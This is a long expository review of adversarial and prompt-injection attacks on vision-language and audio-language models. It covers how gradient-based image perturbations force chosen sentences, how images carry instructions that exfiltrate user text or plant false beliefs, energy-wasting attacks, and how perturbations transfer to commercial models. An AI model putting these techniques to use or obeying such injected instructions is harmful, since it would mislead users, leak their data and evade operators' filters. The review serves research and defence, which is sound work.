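# Attacks on Vision-Language Models and Voice Assistants: Published Techniques and Tested Defences

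## What does an attacker gain when a model accepts images or sound?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. An audio-language model takes sound directly, without first transcribing it. "Voice assistant" is a looser term for any product that acts on spoken requests, however it works internally. All of these systems pass outside material to a language model through a camera, screen, file or microphone, and an attacker can prepare that material in advance.

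*Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) dates research on such attacks from 2014, before vision-language models, when Szegedy and colleagues found that small changes to an input could drastically change a neural network's prediction. The typical target then was an image classifier, and the most an attacker could do was make it give the wrong label. An attacker who manipulates the input to a vision-language model can influence the advice it gives, or make it produce forbidden text or send a command to another program.

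### From a photograph or a recording to an answer

Suppose someone photographs a railway timetable and asks a vision-language model when the next train leaves. Each pixel in the photograph has three brightness values, so a small image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. These go to the encoder, the network that converts an image or sound into numbers the language model can process. One common type, the Vision Transformer, divides the image into square patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. With patches 14 pixels wide, the timetable becomes 256 vectors.

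The language model cannot use these vectors directly. It learned from text, which it splits into tokens (words or pieces of words), and it has its own vector for each token. An adapter, or projector, therefore converts the image vectors into a form the language model can use. The model then processes the image and question vectors together and produces its answer one token at a time.

Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals*, write the chain as M(x, t) = D(P(E(x), E(t))), where encoders E process the image x and the text t, a projector P aligns the results, and a decoder D, nowadays a language model, generates the output. Their list of the models that researchers attack most often shows that developers reuse parts freely, since BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 all have the same type of image encoder. These models date from 2023 and are now outdated,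 but the reuse matters to an attacker because anyone who downloads a public encoder may have a working part of someone else's product.

Sound reaches the language model in much the same way. A microphone signal is a long row of numbers. At 24,000 samples a second, a rate OpenAI uses in its example code, a three-second question becomes 72,000 numbers. *SpeechMedAssist* (2026), a paper on a model for medical consultations, describes the usual design as an encoder, an adapter, a language model and a decoder that turns the reply into speech. In the model from *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025), the encoder compresses the audio into a shorter row of vectors, an adapter of about 122 million parameters converts them, and the language model can take a sequence that mixes stretches of speech and text.

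Builders disagree about how to pass speech to the language model. They can supply the encoder's vectors as they are (continuous features), round each one to the nearest entry in a fixed inventory of sound units (discrete tokens), which the model can treat as extra words in its vocabulary, or do both. According to the survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), models that listen and answer in text tend to use continuous features, while models that handle speech and text jointly tend to use tokens. Rounding loses detail, and when *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025) compared the two under the same conditions, on tasks from transcription to emotion recognition, continuous features generally performed better. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) points out that the choice also determines whether an attacker can work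 on the waveform or on tokens. A slight change in the waveform can slightly shift what the language model reads if it receives continuous features, but if it receives tokens, the change has no effect unless it pushes a sound over the boundary into a different unit.

Older voice assistants gave attackers fewer opportunities. A speech recogniser transcribed what it heard, a language system worked on the transcript, and a synthesiser read out the reply. The transcript left out tone, accent and background noise, so an attack could reach the language system only if the recogniser turned it into words. This design is still available. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* describes it alongside a single model that takes in speech and answers in speech, and GPT-Live, which listens and talks at the same time while a separate backend does the reasoning. One reason OpenAI gives for choosing the older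 design is that a developer can run policy checks on the transcript before the agent responds.

Developers who choose the direct design can still get a transcript, but from a different model. OpenAI tells them to treat it as "a rough guide", and it may arrive after the response. OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) gives an example in which the recogniser wrote "I had otoo accident" while the voice model correctly understood that the caller had had an auto accident. The error was harmless, but it implies that a safety filter reading the transcript is checking different words from those the voice model acted on, and perhaps checking them too late.

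### What the new inputs change

An attacker can change pixels and sound samples by amounts too small to see or hear, whereas text can only be changed in whole steps, and a reader usually notices a swapped word. Researchers normally set a perturbation budget, the largest change they allow, for example 8 of the 255 brightness steps for each value. Even this small budget leaves up to 17 settings for each of the 150,528 numbers in the small timetable photograph, and an attacker with the model's gradients can search that space systematically.

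Many products screen what users type with a classifier that reads only text. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) point out in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, that an instruction in an image or a recording can therefore get past this filter. Developers can add text recognition for images and transcription for sound, which will catch legible or audible words but offer little protection against a perturbation that contains no words. The model's own refusals, which it learned mostly from text, also tend to weaken when the input is an image or sound.

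The last difference concerns what counts as a command. In the railway example, any person can tell that the timetable is data and the question is the instruction. Inside the language model both are vectors in one sequence, and the form of a vector does not determine whose intent it represents. Jain and colleagues see this mixing of trusted instructions with untrusted material (text found in images, retrieved documents, captions, tool output) as a central weakness behind many injection attacks. Plain text has the same problem, since a web page can contain a hostile sentence. Images and sound add more places to put that sentence, including some that the user never chose to show the model, such as the edge of a screenshot or the music behind a video. The harm depends on what the model can do. The voice interface in OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* accepts images and can call functions in a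 developer's software, so an injected command could trigger those functions.

### Aims, access and victims

An attacker might only want the model to misread the timetable photograph and announce the 9:40 as the 10:40. This is wrong perception, and it needs no forbidden topic or odd request. A user might instead upload an image to obtain content that the model was trained to refuse, which is a jailbreak. The maker of a fake timetable might want to control the model's behaviour, so that when the traveller asks about trains, the model recommends the attacker's taxi firm or opens a link. An attacker might also have planted a backdoor by corrupting the model during training, so that it works normally until a chosen trigger, such as a certain logo, appears in the picture.

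Jain and colleagues sort the literature by these four aims but concede that real attacks can have more than one. They list one paper under two headings because its attack plants a backdoor whose effect is a jailbreak. Other surveys use different categories. Dai and colleagues, for example, have a separate class for attacks that drive up the cost of running a model, which the four-part scheme does not treat as a separate aim.

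An attacker's access matters as much as their purpose. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how each small change in the input would change the output. Anyone who downloads an open model can do this. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and read outputs, like an ordinary customer of a commercial service. They can either send many inputs, adjusting each based on the last answer, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. Some cases fall between the two, typically products with a public image encoder and a secret language model.

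Authors define "grey-box" and "black-box" differently. Zhang and colleagues call any attack that queries the victim grey-box and keep "black-box" for attacks that never interact with it before the final attempt. The same experiment can therefore appear under different headings in two surveys.

Accounts of these attacks often leave unclear who the victim is. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the company's rules are the target. In direct prompt injection, the user is also the attacker, and enters an instruction meant to override the developer's, for instance to make a shop's assistant abandon its assigned task. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places the instruction in material that the model processes for its user, and the user is the victim.

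A user who attacks the model also writes the accompanying text, can retry many times, and doesn't need to hide the attack from people. A third party usually has to prepare the image or recording beforehand, without knowing what the user will ask, and has to keep the user from noticing. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this harder case, in which the attacker can alter only the audio data and the listener must not notice the change. A high success rate for jailbreaks by users is therefore weak evidence of the risk from third parties, even on the same model.

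### Counting successes

Most papers summarise their findings as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result. The rate depends on how that result is defined. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the rate for perturbation attacks as the proportion of incorrect predictions, but its formula counts only predictions that match the attacker's target. An altered recording that makes a recogniser write gibberish would therefore be a success under the description but a failure under the formula. For jailbreaks, the paper counts outputs that bypass safety rules or content restrictions, so someone has to judge which outputs qualify.

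An invented case shows how much the decision can matter. An attacker alters a photograph of a museum so that an assistant will tell visitors "The museum is closed today". A researcher tests the altered photograph ten times.

- Four answers contain the sentence word for word and assert it.
- Three convey the same thing in other words, such as "You won't be able to get in today."
- One repeats the sentence only to reject it: the image seems to claim that "The museum is closed today", but the posted hours show that it is open.
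- Two describe the building and mention no closure.

A program that searches for the exact sentence finds it in five of the ten answers and reports a success rate of 50%. A language model used to judge whether each answer would lead a visitor to believe that the museum is closed should report seven successes, or 70%. Only four answers count as successes under both methods, because exact matching misses three paraphrases and wrongly includes one answer that repeats the sentence but rejects the claim. Model judges also make errors, and one might count that answer too and report 80%. The rate also depends on how attempts are counted. If the researcher counts the photograph as successful when any of the ten attempts works, its success rate is 100%.

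Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. In the large table in the survey by Jain and colleagues, for example, the column for impact on performance mixes attack success rates with drops in accuracy, a similarity score of 0.879 and the entry "Consistently high", so it shouldn't be used to rank attacks.

The survey's counts of what researchers have studied are more useful. It discusses 88 works, of which 65 have full empirical details. Of those 65, 58 involve images or video and 9 involve audio. 36 assume black-box access, 16 assume white-box access, 4 assume partial access, and 9 mix several levels. Grouped by aim, 20 target correct perception, 21 safety rules, 14 control of behaviour and 11 training, with one work counted twice. So the field is not confined to attackers who have the model's weights, though many of the black-box attacks rely on open models as stand-ins.

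Only three of the nine audio works attack today's kind of system through sound without images. Four others also involve images, and the remaining two are attacks on speech recognition from 2017 and 2018, which predate audio-language models.

Part of the gap may come from the selection rules. Jain and colleagues exclude preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, although their reference list gives many of the included works only in preprint form. Excluding preprints tends to leave out the newest work in a field this young, and much of the research on audio-language models is new. Jain and colleagues interpret the imbalance as a sign of uneven research coverage and decline to conclude from it which channel carries the greater risk.

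## How can a barely visible change to an image control what a model says?

Suppose the maker of the fake timetable wants a vision-language model to announce the 9:40 train as the 10:40. Some of the small changes the perturbation budget allows will make the false time more likely to appear in the answer. Finding one is an optimisation problem, and someone with the model's weights can tackle it with the same mathematics developers use to train the model.

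### The search for a perturbation

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability, which depends on the image, the question and the words it has already produced. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these. Call the image x, the question t, the perturbation δ and the attacker's sentence y, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The attacker looks for the δ that makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

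−[log p(y₁ | x + δ, t) + log p(y₂ | y₁, x + δ, t) + log p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x + δ, t) + …]

Every value in δ must stay between −ε and ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. The loss would be zero if the model were certain to produce the sentence, and it grows as the sentence becomes less likely. This is a targeted attack. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong answer, so they replace y with the correct answer and maximise the loss.

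Jain and colleagues point out that how the attacker measures the size of δ also affects the result. Capping the largest change leads to tiny changes all over the picture, while capping the number of changed values leads to a few changes that may be large.

The gradient of the loss lists, for each brightness value in the image, the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, produces the whole list in one backward pass through the network. Without it, the attacker would have to change each of the small timetable photograph's 150,528 values separately and run the model each time. Instead of adjusting the weights, as a developer does in training, the attacker keeps them fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the image.

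These slopes are accurate only close to the current image, so one large change in their direction may not have the intended effect. The attacker instead makes a small update, computes a new gradient from the altered image, and repeats. After each update, the attacker resets any value that has exceeded the budget to the nearest allowed value. For example, if a pixel value starts at 120 and the budget is 4, an update that would raise it to 125 leaves it at 124.

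Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, measured how the number of updates to an image affects an attack's success. They changed each pixel value in 100 photographs by at most one brightness step. After 10 updates, none of the photographs made the model produce the sentence they had chosen. After 100 updates, 12% did, and after 5,000, 83% did. Making the model's descriptions less accurate took far fewer updates. A standard score for caption quality fell from 73.88 after one update to 38.57 after ten.

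### Why thousands of tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why small changes to brightness values can be enough to alter an image classifier's output. They started with a simple model that multiplies each brightness value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. To raise the score, the attacker increases every value that has a positive weight and decreases every value that has a negative one, each by the maximum allowed amount, ε. Every change then raises the score, so with n values and weights of average size m, the total increase is ε × m × n.

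The timetable photograph has n = 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.001 and every value moves by 4/255 of the full brightness range, or about 0.0157, each value contributes only about 0.0000157 to the score. When each change has the same sign as its weight, the contributions add up to about 2.36. If the signs are random instead, most contributions cancel, and the typical total is roughly 0.006, because it grows with the square root of n, which is about 388. Both altered photographs differ from the original by the same amount at every point, but the aligned changes move the score about 388 times as far. If the score is the logarithm of the odds between two labels, the aligned changes multiply the odds by more than 10, and the random ones shift them by less than 1%.

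This also explains how a model can cope well with ordinary camera noise and still be easy to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the simple case on a model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of altered ones. The changes were large enough to see, but people could still read the digits. On a much bigger network that classified photographs, a change about as small as an 8-bit image can record changed the label of their example. Training on randomly signed changes barely helped, lowering one digit classifier's error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 86.2%.

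Goodfellow and colleagues had to assume that a real network, which is not a weighted sum, behaves much like one near any given image. In a direct test reported in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), networks were significantly less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions, which counts against this assumption. The weighted sum still helps explain why an input with very many values gives an attacker so much room, but it poorly describes what happens inside the network as the image changes. The weaker linearity also fits the slow progress that Schlarmann and Hein saw towards a chosen sentence, since a straight-line forecast from the original image would be wrong well before the end of the search.

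### From a wrong label to a chosen sentence

A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so an attacker who wants a particular wrong label has to push one score above the rest. To make a model produce a particular sentence, the attacker has to succeed at every token. If a model gives each of ten target tokens a probability of 0.9 and picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, it will produce the complete sentence only about 35% of the time. At 0.99 per token, it will do so about 90% of the time. Three studies from 2023 showed that image perturbations could make models produce whole target sentences. The models they tested are now outdated and their success rates are mainly of historical interest, but later work still builds on their methods.

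Schlarmann and Hein studied what happens when an honest user asks a model to caption a picture that somebody else has altered. They attacked OpenFlamingo, an open-source version of the Flamingo model, and assumed that the attacker had its weights. They counted an attack as successful if the caption contained the exact target text. For "Please reset your password", the success rate was 51.66% with a budget of 1/255 and 100% with 4/255. For a longer false claim about the side effects of vaccination, the rates were 4% and 83.8%. Their untargeted attack with the larger budget lowered the caption score on one set of photographs from 84.01 to 1.69. Human captions shuffled among the wrong photographs scored 3.01, so the model's captions for the altered pictures were worse than random ones.

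A false caption affects only a single answer. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) wanted an effect that would last for the rest of the conversation. They first put the instruction openly into the picture as text or into the recording as speech, but this had no effect on the two open models they used, LLaVA and PandaGPT. They then tried to find an image whose vectors would match those of the written instruction. This also failed, because the image encoder and the language model's vocabulary were trained separately and place their vectors in different regions.

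Bagdasaryan and colleagues exploited the fact that a chatbot sends the earlier conversation back through the language model with each new question. They computed a perturbation that made the model's first answer state the attacker's instruction as if it were the model's own. From the second question onwards, this statement was part of the model's input, and the model followed it. An altered image made LLaVA talk like a pirate, and an altered recording made PandaGPT keep mentioning Italy. The models could still answer questions about what the image or recording contained.

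Bagdasaryan and colleagues presented proofs of concept, with examples but no success rates, and set no limit on the size of the perturbation. The user can also see the instruction in the first answer. The researchers did show that an attacker needs to control only one answer to influence the ones that follow, provided that the model is good at following instructions and keeping track of the conversation, both of which newer models do better.

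In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) addressed a different limitation, that a third party rarely knows what the user will ask. They computed each image using 52,000 varied instructions and tested it on 1,000 others. They tried four kinds of attack on a larger version of LLaVA. One made the model print a fixed sentence with a link to a malicious website. Another made it copy the user's text into a command that would email it to the attacker. A third made it answer as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. The fourth made it produce forbidden content that it would normally refuse to give.

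It is hard to write thousands of sample answers that are all consistent with one false belief, so the Eiffel Tower attack used the model's own predictions instead. Bailey and colleagues told the model in plain text that the tower is in Rome and recorded the probabilities it assigned to each possible next token across many questions. They then searched for an image that would reproduce those probabilities without the text. With the best image, the model also answered related questions as if the tower were in Rome, naming the Tiber as the river beside it.

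| Largest change per value | Prints the chosen sentence | Copies out the user's text | Places the tower in Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 or 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 85% |

Bailey and colleagues summarise these results as success rates of over 80% for every type of attack, using small perturbations. That is fair for the first two columns, but the false-belief attack passes 80% only when the attacker may change the image without limit, and it hardly works at 8/255. Making a model output a fixed sentence is evidently much easier than changing what it says about a subject.

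In the middle column, the attack's success rate drops from 80% to 73% when the budget rises from 4/255 to 8/255. A larger budget should never make an attack harder, because it allows every image that the smaller budget allows. The search probably stopped at a worse image under the larger budget. Failed attacks are therefore weak evidence of safety, because a longer or better search may succeed.

An attacker may also control only one region of the image given to the model, such as an advertisement in a screenshot. Bailey and colleagues tested attacks that changed only a square patch of the image, with no limit on how much the patch could change. A patch in a fixed position that covered 7% of the image produced the chosen sentence 95% of the time. When the patch could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half of the image to reach 98%.

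For comparison, an automated attack that adds meaningless text to the user's question produced the exact sentence only 13.5% of the time. Most of its failures did contain the sentence, followed by a few stray words, so part of the gap comes from the strict scoring. The images failed completely on a model that had not been used to create them. Whether such images can be made to work on commercial products is a separate question.

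### When the user asks something else

At budgets of 1/255 and 2/255, Bailey and colleagues had no success with the fixed sentence, whereas Schlarmann and Hein succeeded about half the time with their short sentence at 1/255. The two studies used different models and scoring. Schlarmann and Hein's task was also easier, because their images had to work with only one fixed request for a caption.

The gradient depends on the question as well as the image, because the model uses the vectors of both to produce its answer. A change that makes "unknown" likely after a question about the colour of a bus may therefore do little when the user asks how many people are waiting for it. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on OpenFlamingo in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, with a budget of 16/255. They tried to make the model answer "unknown" to every question, whether it asked for a caption,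 a category or a detail. Images computed for a single question succeeded 22% of the time on average. Using ten questions in the calculation raised the rate to 62%, and adding more had little further effect.

Luo and colleagues then made the questions resist the attack. While changing the image to make "unknown" more likely, they also changed the questions' vectors to make it less likely. The image therefore had to work against increasingly resistant questions, including combinations of vectors that don't correspond to any readable text. They then discarded the altered questions and tested the image with ordinary ones. Success rose to 74% overall, with 98% for specific questions about the picture and 34% for captions.

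In these experiments the attacker wants the same answer to everything, which makes the tampering easy to notice. Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Answer It or Not?*, made the effect depend on the question in order to protect privacy. Someone who posts a photograph may want to stop a model from reading the name on a driving licence while still letting it describe the room. Bai and colleagues alternated between two kinds of update, one that pushed the answers to private questions towards "unknown" and one that preserved the answers to general questions. They also used Luo and colleagues' method of altering the questions, and added a simple classifier to check that an altered private question still counted as private.

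They tested 200 photographs with 240 private questions and 190 general ones, most of which were not used in the search. The model answered "unknown" to 93.0% of the private questions and gave nearly its original answer to 92.4% of the general ones. Luo and colleagues' method blocked 91.3% of the same private questions but preserved only 55.3% of the general answers. The paper is recent, but its main model, BLIP-2, dates from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. On another model from the same period, the images produced "unknown" for only 9.6% of private questions.

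An attacker could use the same technique. If an altered image of a timetable made the model answer wrongly about one train but correctly about all the others, the change would pass a casual check. Bai and colleagues tested refusals, not false answers, so their results suggest this attack is possible but don't demonstrate it.

Some answers seem easier to force than others, depending on the model and the method. Luo and colleagues had their best result with the word "metaphor", at 87%. Bai and colleagues tried seven targets and had their worst result with the same word, at 35.5%, while "0" reached 99%. Neither group found that the length or meaning of the target explained the differences.

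Products often resize, compress or otherwise process an image before the model receives it, which can disrupt a finely tuned perturbation. Bai and colleagues tried five such operations. Rotation had the largest effect, reducing the blocking rate for private questions from 93.0% to 62.0%. Blurring, adding noise, changing the brightness and reducing the number of brightness levels each lowered it to between 80% and 82%. The share of general answers that stayed the same also fell, to about 80% in all five cases. Bai and colleagues note that these operations substantially change the model's answers anyway, so the preprocessing itself causes some of that drop.

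Bailey and colleagues had earlier tested their images against noise and JPEG compression. The images that held up best contained the large movable patches, where the search had produced visible shapes and lettering. Neither team computed its images to survive this processing. An attacker who expects the processing can account for it in the search, and can do the same for other defences, such as more robust encoders.

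### Attacks without a target sentence

An attacker may want to disrupt the model's output rather than control what it says. In *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025) looked for images that maximise the model's uncertainty about the next token, which is greatest when it gives many tokens similar probabilities. The model then produces incoherent text or confident errors. They computed each image against several open models at once and found that a single image could disrupt all of them. They also report effects on newer models outside the group. One defensive use they propose is for website owners to embed such images to keep AI agents from working reliably on their sites.

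Other attacks try to waste time and electricity by making the model write longer answers. A language model runs once for every token it writes and stops when it produces a special end marker or reaches a limit set by the operator. An attacker can therefore look for a perturbation that makes the end marker unlikely. *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (2024) introduced images perturbed in this way for four models and tested them on captioning, question answering and visual reasoning. Some later attacks make the model repeat itself, and another, Hidden Tail, can make it produce tokens that the user never sees.

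*Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (Ni, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines an altered image with altered text. The image makes the model less likely to stop early, and a prompt of up to 200 words, assembled partly from the model's own earlier answers, encourages it to continue. With a budget of 8/255 and a limit of 512 tokens per answer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from 2025, took more than 4.6 times as long as on the clean input and used an estimated 5.3 times as much energy. BLIP-2 took 36.6 times as long and used an estimated 32.7 times as much energy. The energy figures are rough because Ni and colleagues multiplied the running time by power readings taken at the end of each answer.

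The ratios depend heavily on how much a model normally writes. With a limit of 512 tokens, a 10-token answer can become about 51 times as long, but a 100-token answer can only become about 5 times as long. A lower limit would reduce the damage but also cut off some legitimate long answers. Ni and colleagues tested a neutral prompt of the same length to check whether the long prompt alone was responsible. They concluded that the effect came from the combination of image and text. They also saw almost no repetition, so a filter that looks for loops would probably miss this attack.

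The attack requires control of the prompt, so the attacker is the user and the operator pays. Ni and colleagues expect it to matter most for free or flat-rate services, where one person's expensive requests can also slow down everyone else's. Customers who pay by the token would mainly increase their own bills. If an image worked without a special prompt, a third party could put it on a web page for other people's assistants to read, which could shift the cost to those people.

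## Do images made on open models also fool commercial ones?

The developers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 keep the weights private, so an attacker can't compute gradients for these models. The attacker can instead make an image using open models and send it to the closed one. If the image works there too, the attack has transferred. The images that Bailey and colleagues made did not transfer. Several later attacks do transfer to commercial products, but most make the model describe a different picture from the one it was sent, which is a simpler aim than making it write a chosen sentence or break its rules.

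### What different encoders have in common

Suppose an attacker wants commercial models to describe a photograph of a bus as a dog on a beach. They take a real photograph of a dog on a beach, the target, and alter the bus photograph until an open encoder gives the two pictures similar vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With several encoders f₁, f₂ and so on, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ, within the budget, that makes this sum as small as possible:

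[1 − cos(f₁(x + δ), f₁(target))] + [1 − cos(f₂(x + δ), f₂(target))] + …

The attacker's calculation does not use a language model. The attacker hopes that the commercial product's hidden encoder will also give the altered bus image an embedding close to the dog's, and that the product's language model will then describe a dog.

It is reasonable to expect images made on open encoders to fool commercial models too, because many encoders learned from similar material. CLIP, the best-known family, learns from captioned images to represent each picture close to its caption. Any encoder trained this way has to separate dogs from buses, so a change that adds dog-like features for one often does so for another. A search on a single encoder will also exploit quirks that the others lack, while a search on several favours changes that work on all of them. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective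 Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) hypothesised that encoders share meaning in this way. Their success rates fell by about 40% when they used one encoder instead of a group.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. They made images on one encoder and measured how close the images came to the target inside others. Images made on one CLIP encoder scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on five other CLIP encoders, but between 0.09 and 0.21 on three versions of DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. Training therefore seems to matter, and an attacker who doesn't know how the hidden encoder was trained has a reason to include different encoder families in the search.

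### Why matching small regions helps

A single vector for the whole picture constrains the search too little, so the search can bring the bus's vector close to the dog's without adding anything another model would recognise as a dog. Li and colleagues saw signs of this in earlier attacks that had failed, where the perturbations covered the picture almost evenly and had no clear shapes. Depending on the attack and the model, between 6% and 76% of the failed attempts produced vague descriptions with words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

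M-Attack compares random crops of the altered image with the target. Each large region therefore has to resemble the target on its own, and because the crops overlap, the regions also have to fit together. Matching whole images brought the altered image closest to the target on the open encoders but had the lowest success rate on the commercial models, because the search had fitted the open encoders too closely. Most of the improvement came from cropping the altered image, and cropping the target as well added little.

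Zhao and colleagues then found a weakness in M-Attack. Shifting a crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch that a Vision Transformer processes. Two crops that shared most of their pixels could therefore produce gradients almost at right angles, so successive updates did little to reinforce one another. Their improved version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from several crops before each update.

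The reasoning is that each gradient consists of a direction common to all crops plus a remainder specific to one crop. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over K crops is at most

σ²/K + (K − 1)ρσ²/K

Averaging the gradients from four crops leaves their common direction unchanged and cuts the variance of the remainders to a quarter if the remainders are uncorrelated. If their correlation is 0.2, the limit is 0.40σ², because the part they share doesn't cancel. This proves only that the gradient on the open encoders becomes steadier, so whether the images transfer better has to be tested. When Zhao and colleagues removed the averaging, the attack's success rate fell from 68% to 57% on GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 44% on its sister model, GPT-6 Luna.

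*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate form of local matching, which groups similar patches, pairs the groups in the altered picture with groups in the target, and gives less weight to groups that have no good counterpart. Without this step, the average success rate on six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 69.2%.

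### From Bard to the current models

In 2023, Dong and colleagues attacked Google's Bard chatbot with images made on open models. Li and colleagues cite a success rate of 22% and say Bard rejected another 5% of the images. In 2025, Li and colleagues reran the method on newer models, trying to make them describe a chosen target. It succeeded 9% of the time on GPT-4o, 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

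M-Attack did far better on the same models. With a budget of 16/255, its success rate was 95% on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and 94% on o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. The figure of over 90% in the paper's subtitle holds only for OpenAI's models. The rate was 78% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of these models are now outdated.

Zhao and colleagues first released M-Attack-V2 in February 2026 and have since tested it on newer models. It succeeded 100% of the time on GPT-5, up from 98% for the original M-Attack. It succeeded less often on GPT-6 Astra (60%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (61%), up from 40% for M-Attack on both. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, the success rate rose from 85% to 97%.

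Those figures come from 100 pairs of pictures, so chance can move a rate near 60% by about ten points either way. In two tests with apparently the same settings, M-Attack-V2 scored 58% and 76% on GPT-6 Luna. A test with 1,000 pairs gave 53% on GPT-6 Astra and 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol, which are safer figures to quote.

Jia and colleagues used 1,000 pairs for their main tests. In August 2026 they tried their attack on five commercial models that they had not used to develop it. They also tried M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack, another recent method that combines several kinds of encoder, on the same models. The budget was again 16/255. Each model described the altered picture and the target in at most 25 words, and GPT-4o rated how similar the two descriptions were. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a success.

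| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

The 66.7% average depends on the mix of models, three of which come from OpenAI. If each provider counts equally, it rises to about 72%.

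The same attack averaged 75.0% on six slightly older commercial models. Jia and colleagues chose some of its settings by checking results on those six, so the five new models are a fairer test of an attacker who gets no feedback from the target. They made these choices on 100 pairs, which were evidently easier, since all three attacks scored about ten points higher on them than on the full 1,000. This is another reason to distrust headline rates from small samples.

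### Why do rates differ between providers?

In 2025 Claude looked much more resistant than GPT. The results of the same attack on newer models reverse that ranking:

| Provider | M-Attack in 2025 | M-Attack in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 95% (GPT-4o) | 40% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Anthropic | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 85% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
| Google | 78% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 88% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

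Both studies used 100 pairs, a budget of 16/255 and a success threshold of 0.3. Their judges differed, but each study judged all providers the same way, and a separate count of matching keywords shows the same reversal. Claude's resistance in 2025 was evidently not a lasting property of Anthropic's models.

Part of the earlier gap came from the attackers' choice of open encoders. Zhao and colleagues made images on pairs of encoders and tried them on three commercial models. Images from two CLIP encoders with 32-pixel patches fooled Claude 3.7 in 70% of cases, compared with 16% for a pair with 16-pixel patches and 6% for a pair with 14-pixel patches. On GPT-4o the 32-pixel pair worked least well, at 79%, compared with 96% and 94% for the other two. Images from a mixed set of four encoders fooled Claude 3.7 in 67% of cases and GPT-4o in 99%. These results show which images fool each model,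 but not which encoder Claude 3.7 contained. A plausible guess is that it resembled the 32-pixel encoders.

On the GPT-6 models, adding two encoders from outside the CLIP family raised M-Attack-V2's success by 7 to 14 points. M-Attack-V2 also beat MPCAttack by 24 to 32 points when both used the same encoders, so the choice of encoders is only one factor.

Extra reasoning seems to make little difference. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on GPT-5 in 100%, 96% and 99% of cases at low, medium and high reasoning effort. OpenAI's o3 sometimes detected suspicious marks and zoomed in on them, but its final answer still described something close to the target, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning happens in text after the encoder has produced its vectors, and that a reasoning model probably shares its visual parts with the ordinary version. The measurements are consistent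 with this explanation, but outsiders can't inspect the models' visual parts to confirm it.

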